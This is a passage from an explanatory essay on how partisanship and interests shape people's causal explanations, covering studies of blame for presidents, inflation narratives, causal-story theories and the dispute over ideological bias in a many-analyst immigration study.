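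They also asked how each president since Ronald Reagan had changed each trend, for instance from neutral to bad. These questions left less room for interpretation, and liberals and conservatives disagreed less, but they still differed by about 1 point on an 11-point scale with the real names and by about 0.4 with the alien ones. The researchers suspect that some participants had recognised the American presidents.

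Despite their paper's title, Caddick and Rottman say their results can't separate political motives from the reasonable use of prior knowledge. Someone who sees the real names can remember a recession that began before a president took office, or a Congress that blocked his plans. These are good reasons to read the graph differently, but they are also the facts a person who wanted to excuse the president would look for.

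### Why some people are poor

Social conditions are harder to attribute to one person, but the two main American parties also disagree about their causes. Suhay, Tenenbaum and Bartola (2022), in *Explanations for Inequality and Partisan Polarization in the U.S., 1980–2020*, collected the explanations for inequality in all 22 platforms the parties published in that period. Each platform contained between 6 and 97 explanations.

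Republicans blamed individuals, families and communities more often than Democrats did, but both parties blamed society or its institutions more often than individuals. From 1980 to 1996, more than half of Republican explanations blamed government, for example for badly designed policies. Democrats mostly blamed unequal access to education and jobs, though in 2020, for the first time, they mentioned discrimination more often than unequal access.

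Explanations also changed as the parties' positions did. Democrats talked more about family and culture between 1988 and 2000, when the party was moving towards the centre. By 2020 they had stopped blaming individuals or families. Republicans said more about unequal opportunity under George W. Bush, who campaigned on "compassionate conservatism", and much less from 2012. One researcher sorted the explanations into categories and another reviewed the results, so the exact proportions depend partly on their judgment.

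Surveys of the public show a similar divide. Over about two decades, Democrats became more doubtful that hard work leads to success in America, and Republicans became more confident that it does, though their views changed less. Some of this shift came from people switching to the party that shared their views. Suhay and her colleagues conclude from the size and timing of the shift that people also adopted the views of the party they were already in.

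Disputes about inequality are partly about facts, since Republican politicians tend to play down how much of it there is. The economists Alberto Alesina, Matteo Ferroni and Stefanie Stantcheva looked at facts and causes separately in a large survey about the gaps between Black and white Americans, and found that the sharpest disagreements were about causes. White Democrats and Black respondents mostly cited past and present circumstances, such as slavery and discrimination, while white Republicans more often cited individuals' own decisions. Teenagers already held views much like those of their parents' party. People's support for policies to reduce the gaps depended more on what they thought had caused the gaps than on how large they thought the gaps were.

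In 2002 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published five studies suggesting that liberals and conservatives have the same first reaction to a poor or sick person, which is to blame the person. Their views seemed to diverge afterward, when liberals tended to think again and consider the person's circumstances. When the researchers kept people busy with another mental task, liberals blamed the person about as much as conservatives did.

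So extra thought moved the first answer toward the thinker's values. The change may still be an improvement, because people tend to overlook circumstances. Conservatives can also reconsider their first answers. In later experiments by Skitka's group, they were more inclined than liberals to look for circumstances that might excuse American marines accused of killing civilians.

### Whether people mean what they say

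All of this evidence comes from what people tell researchers, and some people may answer to support their side rather than to report what they believe. Suppose a Republican thinks the economy did well under Biden but that Biden deserves no credit for it. If a survey asks only how the economy is doing, he may say "badly" to criticize Biden. He would then appear to disagree about the facts, when he really disagrees about the cause.

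Some people do answer insincerely. After Trump's 2017 inauguration, two researchers showed Americans photographs of his crowd and of Obama's larger one and asked which photograph showed more people. About 15 per cent of Republicans chose Trump's, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether paying people for correct answers would make them more accurate. In 2004 and 2008, during George W. Bush's presidency, they asked Americans factual questions about topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and the number of people without health insurance, and offered some of them one or two dollars per correct answer. Without payment, 39.6 per cent of partisans' answers were wrong in a direction that suited their party and 28.1 per cent were wrong in the other direction, a difference of 11.5 points. With payment, the difference fell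 to 6.1 points.

In the 2008 survey, simply asking people to answer as accurately as possible reduced bias about as much as the money did. Both seemed to work less well when the questions mentioned President Bush, although that difference could have been due to chance. Politically knowledgeable people were the most biased without an incentive, and the incentives affected them the most. This suggests that many of them knew, or could have worked out, a better answer than the one they first gave.

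The effect is usually smaller than that. In 2026 Graham reanalysed 44 studies that tried to make partisans' answers more sincere, by paying them or in other ways. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of his review, reports that these methods reduced the gap between the parties by about 25 per cent on average. Stronger partisans were no more likely to exaggerate. Graham also points out that an incentive can narrow the gap without exposing a lie. A person who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess that it is high because she dislikes the president, and guess more carefully if money is at stake. If she doesn't take that care when she votes, her first answer may better reflect how she thinks about politics.

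Graham tested the problem again after Trump returned to office in 2025, when Republicans suddenly became positive about the economy and Democrats negative. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 2,800 Americans predicted growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. Without payment, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats'. Offering two dollars for a correct prediction reduced the gap to 0.38, a change small enough to be due to chance. People offered the money spent longer on the questions, so they seem to have tried harder. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, but he did not rule out a small effect of payment or claim that the result would hold for other subjects.

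People may also be franker about their own lives than about the country. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, a study of daily Gallup polls, found that politics affected answers about society more than answers about personal finances. Even views of the national economy can stay fairly stable when the president changes. In *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability*, Ang, Reeves and colleagues (2022) found that individuals' views were largely stable after the 2016 election, and that the shifts in each party's favour were modest.

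These tests are about facts. It is much harder to pay people for being right about a cause, such as why births fell, because there is rarely an official answer. The closest test concerns a false explanation, that fraud decided the 2020 American election. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) encouraged people to be honest, let them answer without revealing their own view, and let them bet on predictions made by believers in the fraud. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, but only about half of them were confident that it was true.

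## Choosing a cause for the blame and remedies it implies

Blaming a president for a recession also suggests a remedy, which is to elect someone else. Less personal causes can work the same way. If births fell because rents rose, landlords and planners look responsible and building more homes looks sensible, whereas a fall caused by declining churchgoing would give no reason to build more homes. A reader can therefore like or dislike an explanation before seeing any evidence for it.

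### Naming a culprit

Nearly every event has many causes, and people usually call only one or two of them "the cause". The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought they pick one they can control. People say that mosquito bites cause malaria because they can kill mosquitoes or sleep under nets, even though a bite leads to malaria only if the mosquito carries the parasite and the person lacks immunity. Whether people are willing to change a cause may matter more than whether they can. A government could prevent road deaths by banning cars, but few people would say that the existence of cars caused a crash.

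The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) that people tend to put up with a hardship while they think it is bad luck. It becomes a political issue once they believe that somebody caused it and somebody could stop it. Groups therefore compete to win acceptance for their own account of the cause. The winners may be able to make another group pay for the damage, or put themselves in charge of fixing the problem.

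Stone divided these narratives into four kinds, according to whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. The general examples below come from Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on public administration. The examples about births are invented.

| Kind | General example | Story about births | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
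| Accidental | A hurricane | A pandemic kept couples apart | Nobody |
| Intentional | Cigarette makers kept selling after seeing evidence of harm | Employers force out pregnant women to save money | Employers |
| Mechanical | A flawed alert system slowed the correction of a false missile warning in Hawaii | Officials automatically apply an old tax rule that penalises marriage | Whoever wrote the rule |
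| Inadvertent | An American law to close gaps between pupils drew money away from gifted children | Councils protected the countryside and priced young couples out of homes | Councils, for carelessness |

Advocates can often attribute the same fact to different kinds of cause. High rents might be an accident of population growth, a landlords' scheme or an unforeseen result of planning rules, and a tenants' group and a landlords' association will probably prefer different explanations. Stone argued from examples, though, and did not measure how often people choose a story for the blame it assigns.

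Causes and remedies are also less closely connected than these stories suggest. Better contraception probably lowered births, but few people who want more births propose taking it away. A cash payment to parents might raise births even if a shortage of cash didn't cause the fall. A mistaken belief about the cause can also lead people to a harmful remedy. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a review of research on how people think about causes, cites a finding by Binetti and colleagues that 60 per cent of Americans believe high interest rates cause high inflation. These people support cutting rates to control prices, but cuts would tend to push prices up.

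### Disliking the remedy

If a cause suggests a remedy, people who dislike the remedy have a motive to reject the cause. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested a closely related idea, that people who dislike a remedy become less willing to believe in the problem. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed response. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 per cent of Republicans thought temperatures would rise at least that much when the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Democrats' answers were the same either way.

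Another experiment produced a similar reaction on the left. When the proposed answer to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

The effect on Republicans is very large, but the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so each of the two percentages probably comes from a few dozen Republicans at most. Campbell and Kay called for larger samples. The design also shares the weakness of the older experiments on motivated reasoning. A Republican who sees a climate warning next to a carbon tax may suspect that a liberal campaigner wrote it, and so trust it less.

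Other researchers tested the idea on COVID-19 in September 2020. They showed Americans a one-minute video that stressed either government regulation or market competition, and analysed answers from the 438 who finished the survey and passed attention checks. Both videos ended with forecasts of American deaths by the end of the year: 280,000 if people followed health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. Participants then gave their own estimates. Conservatives who saw the market video gave higher estimates than those who saw the regulation video, but only for the case where people followed the guidelines. Support for free markets made a similar difference only for the case where people didn't follow them. The theory doesn't explain this pattern, so the experiment supports it only weakly.

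Surveys can't settle the direction of cause and effect either. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more strongly in climate change were also more supportive of climate policies, and the link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. They point out that dislike of the policies might lower belief in the problem, or doubts about the problem might lower support for the policies.

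Participants in all of these studies judged how serious a problem was, not what caused it. Still, someone who hates subsidies seems to have at least as strong a motive to doubt that expensive child care lowered births as to doubt that births fell.

### Hopeful stories

Economists have tried to state such ideas precisely by drawing each causal narrative as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Someone might think, for example, that high rents delay marriage and that later marriage lowers births:

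rents → age at marriage → births

According to Ambuehl and colleagues, the missing arrows are the most informative part of such a diagram. An arrow means that one thing may affect another, while the absence of an arrow rules out a direct effect. This diagram has no arrow straight from rents to births, so rents can affect births only by changing the age at which people marry. In symbols, with R for rents, M for age at marriage and B for births, the probability of any combination of the three is

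P(R, M, B) = P(R) × P(M given R) × P(B given M)

The last term doesn't contain R, so among couples who married at the same age, those with high rents should have as many children as those with low rents. If they have fewer, the diagram is wrong.

*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) uses causal diagrams to explain why false narratives survive. It assumes that people choose a narrative and a policy together, picking the pair that promises the best outcome regardless of which narrative is more accurate. Even a false narrative must be based on data from real events, but its interpretation of the data can be wrong.

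Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate the theory with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose one narrative is that masks reduce infections, which is correct, and another is that they do nothing. In an invented numerical example, infections do 100 units of harm to society if nobody wears a mask and 20 if everybody does, and the nuisance of universal masking is equivalent to 30 units. If a share m of people wear masks, infections do 100 − 80m units of harm.

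- People who believe that masks work expect a total cost of 20 + 30 = 50 if everybody wears one.
- People who believe that masks do nothing expect infections to stay as they are without masks, at a cost of 100 − 80m.

When 90 per cent of people wear masks, the harm from infections is only 28. Under the false narrative, people expect that 28 without the nuisance of a mask, which is better than the 50 they expect under the true one. They start to believe the false narrative and take off their masks. When only 20 per cent wear masks, the harm from infections is 84, and the true narrative becomes more attractive. The two are equally attractive when 62.5 per cent of people wear masks (100 − 80m = 50). Neither narrative can fully replace the other, because each becomes more appealing as the other spreads. If masks became more comfortable and the nuisance fell to 10, the share of people wearing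 them would rise to 87.5 per cent.

If the theory is right, people should be less likely to accept explanations that imply no remedy. Kearney and Levine's explanation, a complex mix of changing norms, suggests no obvious way to raise the birth rate, while one based on child care costs offers hope that legislation would help births recover.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) reports that people switched over time between believing that precautions against COVID-19 worked and believing that they didn't, as their sense of the risk changed and they met conflicting information. Ordinary models of learning can't easily explain this. But when Ambuehl and Thysen tested the theory's main assumption directly in experiments, they found little support for it. Most participants avoided the worst possible outcome instead of pursuing the best one.

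In the mask example, suppose that 90 per cent of people wear masks and someone has no idea which narrative is true. The loss from giving up masks would be 28 at best but 100 if masks work, while the loss from keeping them would be between 50 and 58. A hopeful person would therefore give them up, and a cautious one would keep them. Two of the three people who wrote the review also ran this experiment, so they are not neutral judges of the theory, but a preference for caution when the odds are unknown is also a common finding in other research.

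### Stories fitted afterwards

In a 2021 model by the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, people judge a story by how well it fits the facts. A persuader can exploit this habit, even though it sounds better than picking the most hopeful story. As Ambuehl and colleagues describe the model, the persuader and her audience see the same data. She can look at the data before choosing which interpretation to propose, and the audience adopts it if it makes the data more probable than their own interpretation did.

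Suppose births in a small country rise or fall at random each year, with an even chance of each. Over ten years they rise, rise, fall, rise, rise, fall, fall, rise, fall, fall. Under the true explanation, which is chance, this exact record has a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

A new government happened to take office after the fifth year. One of its opponents notices that births rose in four of the five years before and in only one of the five years since. So she says that births used to have an 80 per cent chance of rising each year, and that the government cut it to 20 per cent. Under her story, each half of the record has a probability of

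0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.082

and the whole record has a probability of 0.082 × 0.082 = 0.0067, or about 1 in 149. Her story makes the record almost seven times as probable as the true one does.

A supporter of the government can do nearly as well by putting the break after the second year, when the previous government happened to cut a child benefit.

| Where the break is | Chance of a rise before | Chance of a rise after | Probability of the record |
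|---|---|---|---|
| No break (true) | 50% | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| After year 2 | 100% | 38% | 1 in 199 |
| After year 5 | 80% | 20% | 1 in 149 |
| After year 8 | 63% | 0% | 1 in 199 |

A break after any of the first nine years would fit the record better than the true explanation does. Whatever had happened in those ten years, the opponent could have told a story about the new government that fit better than the true one. Each half of the record has five years, and births can't rise in exactly half of five years, so the share she reads off each half will always fit better than 50 per cent.

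Her advantage comes from choosing the story after seeing the record. One way to correct for this is to average the record's probability over all the stories she might have told, giving equal weight to each of the nine possible break years and to every possible chance of a rise before and after the break. The average is about 1 in 1,900, and the true story gives the record nearly twice that probability. Someone who hears only the story she chose can't easily make this correction.

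Ambuehl and colleagues report that Barron and Fries tested the model in an experiment, and that participants influenced one another's choices by proposing interpretations of data they could all see. The model probably doesn't describe everyone, because most people in Qiao's experiment averaged over rival explanations and only a minority chose the one that fit best. Ambuehl and colleagues also think people find it hard to judge numerically how well a story fits. Many can tell whether two things are related in the way a story requires, which would protect them against some false stories. It wouldn't protect them against the story about the new government, because births did fall more often after it took office.

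### Why prices rose

As American inflation surged, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 households between November 2021 and June 2022 for *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*. In the first survey, they told 1,029 households that inflation, usually about 2 per cent, had reached 6.2 per cent, and asked them to explain the increase in their own words. They put the same question to 111 academic economists. Research assistants then turned each answer into a causal diagram.

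| Cause mentioned | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Supply chain disruption | 30% | 58% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Corporate greed or price gouging | 8% | 0% |
| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |

The households preferred causes they could blame on someone. Economists also often mentioned government spending, but hardly ever described it as incompetence. The economists' explanations were also more complicated. Of the economists who mentioned either supply or demand, 77 per cent mentioned both, compared with 34 per cent of households.

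Greed may have played a part even though no economist mentioned it. But companies presumably wanted profits just as much in 2019, when inflation was low, so greed alone doesn't explain well why inflation rose. Some households gave a better version of this explanation, in which the pandemic gave companies an opportunity or an excuse to raise prices.

The figures for single causes are fairly reliable. When one research assistant found a particular cause in an answer, another also found it 88 per cent of the time. The diagrams are less reliable. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that two assistants drew exactly the same diagram for only 51 per cent of answers. When one assistant's diagram included an indirect cause, the other's matched it 21 per cent of the time. So the survey is better evidence of which causes people had in mind than of how they thought those causes were connected.

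Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president at the time. After allowing for differences such as age and education, Andre and colleagues found that Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely than Democrats to blame inflation on government mismanagement. They were also 19 points more likely to mention government spending and 14 points more likely to mention energy prices. Democrats were 26 points more likely to blame the pandemic. They also mentioned corporate greed more often, but only 8 per cent of all households mentioned it, so most Democrats did not.

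The 38-point gap partly reflects how the researchers classified answers. They counted an answer as "government mismanagement" even if it said only that Biden and his party were at fault, so the category measures dislike of the president as well as beliefs about prices. Like the credit and blame that partisans give presidents for growth, the gap could come from what people want to be true, different news sources or different views of who is competent.

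People also changed their explanations quickly. The share of households mentioning energy rose from 12 per cent in January 2022 to 28 per cent in March, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Andre and colleagues then ran experiments to test whether a story about the past changes what people expect. In April 2022 they gave some of 2,397 participants an explanation that attributed inflation to pent-up demand, as people spent money they had saved during lockdowns. Others read that the energy crisis was to blame, and a third group read no explanation. Neither explanation included anything about the future, but most people think of pent-up demand as temporary. The third group expected inflation over the next year to average 8.3 per cent, and those who read about pent-up demand expected it to be 0.7 percentage points lower. The energy explanation made no difference, perhaps because energy prices were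 already on everyone's mind.

A similar experiment in June compared the energy story with one that blamed loose monetary policy. The central bank had recently raised interest rates, so people who blamed its earlier policy had reason to expect inflation to fall. Their forecasts were 0.4 points lower.

In another experiment, 997 people read a story that blamed inflation on either government spending or energy. They then saw an expert's forecast that government spending would rise by 6 per cent or fall by 4 per cent over the next year. Among people who had read the spending story, those who saw the high forecast expected 1.8 percentage points more inflation than those who saw the low one. Among people who had read the energy story, the difference was only 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. Both groups believed the forecasts, but only the group that had read the spending story thought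 that spending affected prices.

Ignoring evidence about other causes doesn't require bias. A person who thinks energy drives inflation is right, given that belief, to ignore news about the budget. But a person who picks a cause for the wrong reasons can then make valid inferences from it for years.

The experiments also suggest that many people change their explanations easily. A day after reading about pent-up demand, roughly 40 per cent of those who returned for a second survey mentioned it, compared with 3 per cent of those who had read no explanation. Some may have been repeating what they had read. The explanations came from economists, though, and people might be slower to accept one that blamed their own party.

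### Who supplies the causes

Most people in a survey have little to gain or lose from how they explain inflation, but people who explain trends in public often have a stake in their explanations, and they influence which causes everyone else hears about.

One theory of partisanship compares committed party supporters to press secretaries, who find persuasive reasons for whatever their employers have decided and probably do it better if they believe those reasons. According to the theory, loyal partisans do the same thing without noticing, because they want their party to win arguments. They would therefore tend to be convinced by a cause that puts the other side at fault, since it is useful in an argument. The theory mainly concerns the minority who follow politics closely, since most people have few settled opinions about policy.

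The best evidence that people choose causes for the blame and remedies they imply comes from the experiment by Little and Nunnari, in which people who knew which side they would have to argue for moved towards that side as they read. Evidence from surveys is weaker. In the United States, a partisan's beliefs about abortion predict their beliefs about climate change and the effects of the minimum wage, although the subjects have little connection. Party loyalty would explain this, but people who trust the same politicians and newspapers would also pick up the same beliefs, even if they had no wish to defend anyone.

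News companies may offer agreeable explanations to keep their audiences. *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2024) models a media company that holds people's attention by making them feel hopeful. If everyone in the audience wants the same thing, the company tells them a false but "empowering" story about what they can achieve and gives them overly optimistic news. If they want different things, it does best by offering several stories, and its audience becomes polarized. Political movements have a similar incentive. In the model in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022), false stories are the "glue" that holds coalitions together, and stronger beliefs bring out more supporters to vote. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, coalitions in this model often do best by scapegoating, or claiming that excluding a social group brought good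 times when the real cause was a policy. Both models show that such stories could benefit the companies and parties that tell them, but neither measures how often real newspapers or parties do so.

Public debate could be full of explanations that suit the people promoting them even if nobody lied or reasoned badly. Suppose 100 researchers study falling births without bias, and 15 conclude that rents are the main cause. A housing charity looking for a speaker will invite one of the 15, and a magazine for tenants will publish several. Readers of the magazine may never come across the other 85.

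Specialists may favour causes from their own field for reasons unrelated to politics. In another of Collingwood's examples, a car skids on a bend and overturns. The driver thinks he took the corner too fast, a road surveyor blames the surface, and a car manufacturer blames the design. All three may be right, since each has named the cause he could have changed.

The experimental evidence for this habit is limited. In a study published in 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon asked 23 executives to read about a steel company and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Later studies of managers have had mixed results.

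The economists in the inflation survey might be another example. Andre and colleagues invited people who publish on macroeconomics and monetary economics, and these economists were about seven times as likely as households to mention monetary policy. They know more about it than most households do, but they may also be quicker to think of it. Economists who study how companies set prices might have given different answers, but the survey didn't include them as a separate group.

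## Whether researchers' politics shape their estimates

The economists who explained inflation were giving their opinions. Researchers who estimate an effect from data have less freedom, because a good method should give the same answer whoever uses it. But they make many choices, and there is still dispute about whether their politics influence those choices.

### One question, 1,253 estimates

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is a many-analyst study, in which independent teams answer the same question with the same data. Its 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, tested whether immigration lowers public support for social programmes. They used an international survey that asks people whether the government should be responsible for providing things such as jobs, health care and housing. Each team first reproduced a published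 study of 17 countries, which had found no effect, to give everyone the same starting point. The teams then extended it in whatever way they thought best, with surveys from 1985 to 2016.

The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models, and the typical team submitted 12. The organisers converted every result to the same unit, the change in support when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, for example from 10 to 11 per cent. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth implied that support would fall by about 7 points or more, and another tenth that it would rise by 5 points or more. No two teams made the same major decisions or arrived at the same set of numbers.

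A specification is one complete set of choices about data, measures, controls and statistical model. Reasonable specifications can give opposite answers, as an invented example with two countries shows.

| | Immigrants, 1996 | Support, 1996 | Immigrants, 2016 | Support, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4% | 70% | 6% | 68% |
| Country B | 10% | 80% | 12% | 78% |

One analyst compares the two countries. In both years, country B's immigrant share was 6 points higher and its support for the welfare state was 10 points higher, so each extra point of immigration goes with 1.7 points more support. Another analyst compares each country with its own past. Both countries gained 2 points of immigrants and lost 2 points of support, so each extra point of immigration goes with 1 point less support. The second analyst can object that country B may have liked its welfare state long before the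 immigrants came, and the first can object that something unrelated to immigration may have lowered support everywhere after 1996.

Analysts also have to decide whether to measure immigration as the share of residents who were born abroad or as the net number of people who arrive each year. A country that took in many people decades ago can have a high share and few arrivals. The sociologist Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could choose from two kinds of immigration measure and six kinds of programme. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, and were not looking for the best test.

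Another case supports Engzell's point. An earlier study asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that twenty found significant evidence that they do and nine did not. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2021) reanalysed the football data with one precisely defined question, and the results varied only within a narrow range. So part of the disagreement in such studies comes from vague questions. "Immigration lowers support for welfare" is vague, and so is "housing costs lower the birth rate", which leaves open whose housing costs, which births and over how many years.

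### Whether the estimates followed the politics

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, the most relaxed answers. Fewer than 8 per cent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. The organisers concluded in 2022 that the researchers' characteristics did not explain their results.

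The Harvard economist George Borjas later noticed a pattern in the public data, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, and he wrote it up with Nate Breznau, one of the organisers. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one had chosen 1 or 2. (They made an exception for two teams that met both conditions, which they counted as pro-immigration.)

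| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Strongly negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Strongly positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

An average of 0.014 means that support rises by 1.4 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the immigrant share. The raw averages of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differ by 0.033, or 3.3 points of support. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience, statistical skill and academic discipline, the gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

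Borjas and Breznau traced most of the 0.085 gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams to five choices: whether to combine the programmes into one measure of support, whether to measure immigration by share or by yearly flow, whether to use a model that groups people by country and year, whether to include every available country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. When Borjas and Breznau replaced each model's estimate with the average for its combination, the gap was 0.058, or 68 per cent of the original. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

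The 68 per cent is probably too high. If only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is that team's own result, so replacing one with the other can't make the gap smaller. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this may have happened quite often.

No single modeling choice separates the groups either. *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), which Borjas and Breznau published with the paper, gives the share of each group's models that used each option.

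| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined the programmes | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| Measured immigration by share | 58% | 47% | 50% |
| Grouped people by country and year | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| Used all available countries | 24% | 47% | 25% |
| Used the 2016 survey | 73% | 66% | 60% |

A biased researcher could try several combinations of choices and stop when the result looked right to her, without knowing beforehand which choices lead to which results. Borjas and Breznau suggest something like this as a benign explanation, in which research takes time and people stop looking once they have a result that makes a good story. The experiment has no record of the models that teams tried and dropped, so it can't show whether this happened, or whether anyone did it on purpose.

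### Why the earlier analysis found nothing

The 2022 analysis had compared teams' results after allowing for both their views on immigration and many features of their specifications. Borjas and Breznau reject it because they think views work through the specification:

views → specification → estimate

The missing arrow matters here for the same reason as in the diagram of rents, marriage and births. If views affect the estimate only by affecting the specification, teams with the same specification should get the same estimate whatever their views. The 2022 analysis compared teams with the same specification, so it would have found no effect of politics even if politics had decided every choice. A doctor would make the same mistake by comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs to test whether smoking shortens lives.

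Their criticism is correct, but it only removes a piece of evidence against political bias. Whether any evidence supports such bias depends on the 0.085 figure.

Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the organisers did not design the experiment to test for political bias, and that nobody can assign researchers' politics at random. They also note that only nine teams were anti-immigration, and that some researchers may have hidden anti-immigration views because they knew the organisers would see their answers.

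They also had four or five other participants rate the quality of each research design without knowing whose it was or what it had found. Designs from moderate teams scored highest, 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Strong views may lead to worse designs, but the reviewers had all just reproduced a study that found no effect, so they may have preferred designs that resembled it, and an unusual design can be better.

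### Four teams that did not count

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link between researchers' politics and their results was a statistical artefact. Their main objection is to what they call a coding error, which effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis.

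The problem comes from how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline. They sorted the teams into categories by their members' fields and compared each team only with others in the same category, so a team alone in its category had no comparison. If, in a hypothetical case, a pro-immigration team with an average estimate of −0.05 were the only one with its mix of disciplines, the adjustment would treat −0.05 as the normal result for that mix. The team would stay in the data but would no longer count as evidence against the idea that pro-immigration teams get higher estimates. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that the four teams counted, the effect of politics was no longer statistically significant.

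They also object that Borjas and Breznau measured the outcome and weighted the teams differently from the 2022 paper. The effect was again indistinguishable from zero with the 2022 choices.

A blog post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains a further objection, that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau's own supplement confirms this. With each team weighted equally and no adjustments, the gap is 0.05 (standard error 0.03), which is not significant. Adjusting for discipline alone raises it to 0.10.

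An adjustment can legitimately reveal a link that the raw figures hide. Here is an invented example with eight teams.

| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline X | 3 teams, average 0.00 | 1 team, −0.08 |
| Discipline Y | 1 team, 0.08 | 3 teams, average 0.00 |
| Both disciplines | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Within each discipline the gap is 0.08, but overall it is only 0.04, because most pro-immigration teams belong to the discipline whose methods give lower estimates. Statisticians call this suppression. Borjas and Breznau had a reason to adjust for discipline, since training could affect both a researcher's politics and her methods. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that suppression is rare and often a sign of a faulty model, and that nobody has explained why discipline should hide the effect of politics here. Such a result is also fragile. In the example, the whole gap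 in discipline X depends on a single anti-immigration team, and the real experiment had only nine such teams across all its disciplines.

Both sides tried many alternative analyses and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a significant effect in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient threshold that about one in ten models would pass by chance if there were no effect. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models, varying the controls, the coding of disciplines and the weights. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

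These percentages can't be compared as if they were votes, because most of the 883 models adjust for discipline, and the 81 by design avoid the choices Auspurg and Brüderl object to. Borjas and Breznau had also tried other ways of coding discipline, and the gap remained significant, at 0.068 using only the lead author's field and at 0.080 using 28 categories. But splitting 71 teams into 28 categories probably leaves even more teams as the only one in their category.

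In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They say they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and that their critics offer no new evidence that requires a correction. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that Auspurg and Brüderl's own work may be biased, because they have checked more than ten studies and found fault with every one. That could be true, but people who check studies tend to pick the ones that look doubtful. Auspurg and Brüderl's record also has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

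Commentators have used the same kind of argument against Borjas. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, Smith (2026), an economics blogger who has criticised Borjas's work for years, treats the reanalysis as settling the matter and points out that Borjas's errors always seem to make immigration look bad. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of political views in universities, had welcomed the original paper as substantial evidence for its cause. Both accepted the paper that suited their views, though a reader who distrusts Borjas's earlier work has some reason to distrust the original paper too.

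The experiment doesn't show whether politics influenced the estimates. The effect depends too much on how a few teams are handled in the analysis to count as established. But the lack of a significant result isn't evidence that there is no effect, because the raw gap of 0.05 is compatible with anything from no effect to one larger than Borjas and Breznau reported.

### Which answer would a pro-immigration researcher want?

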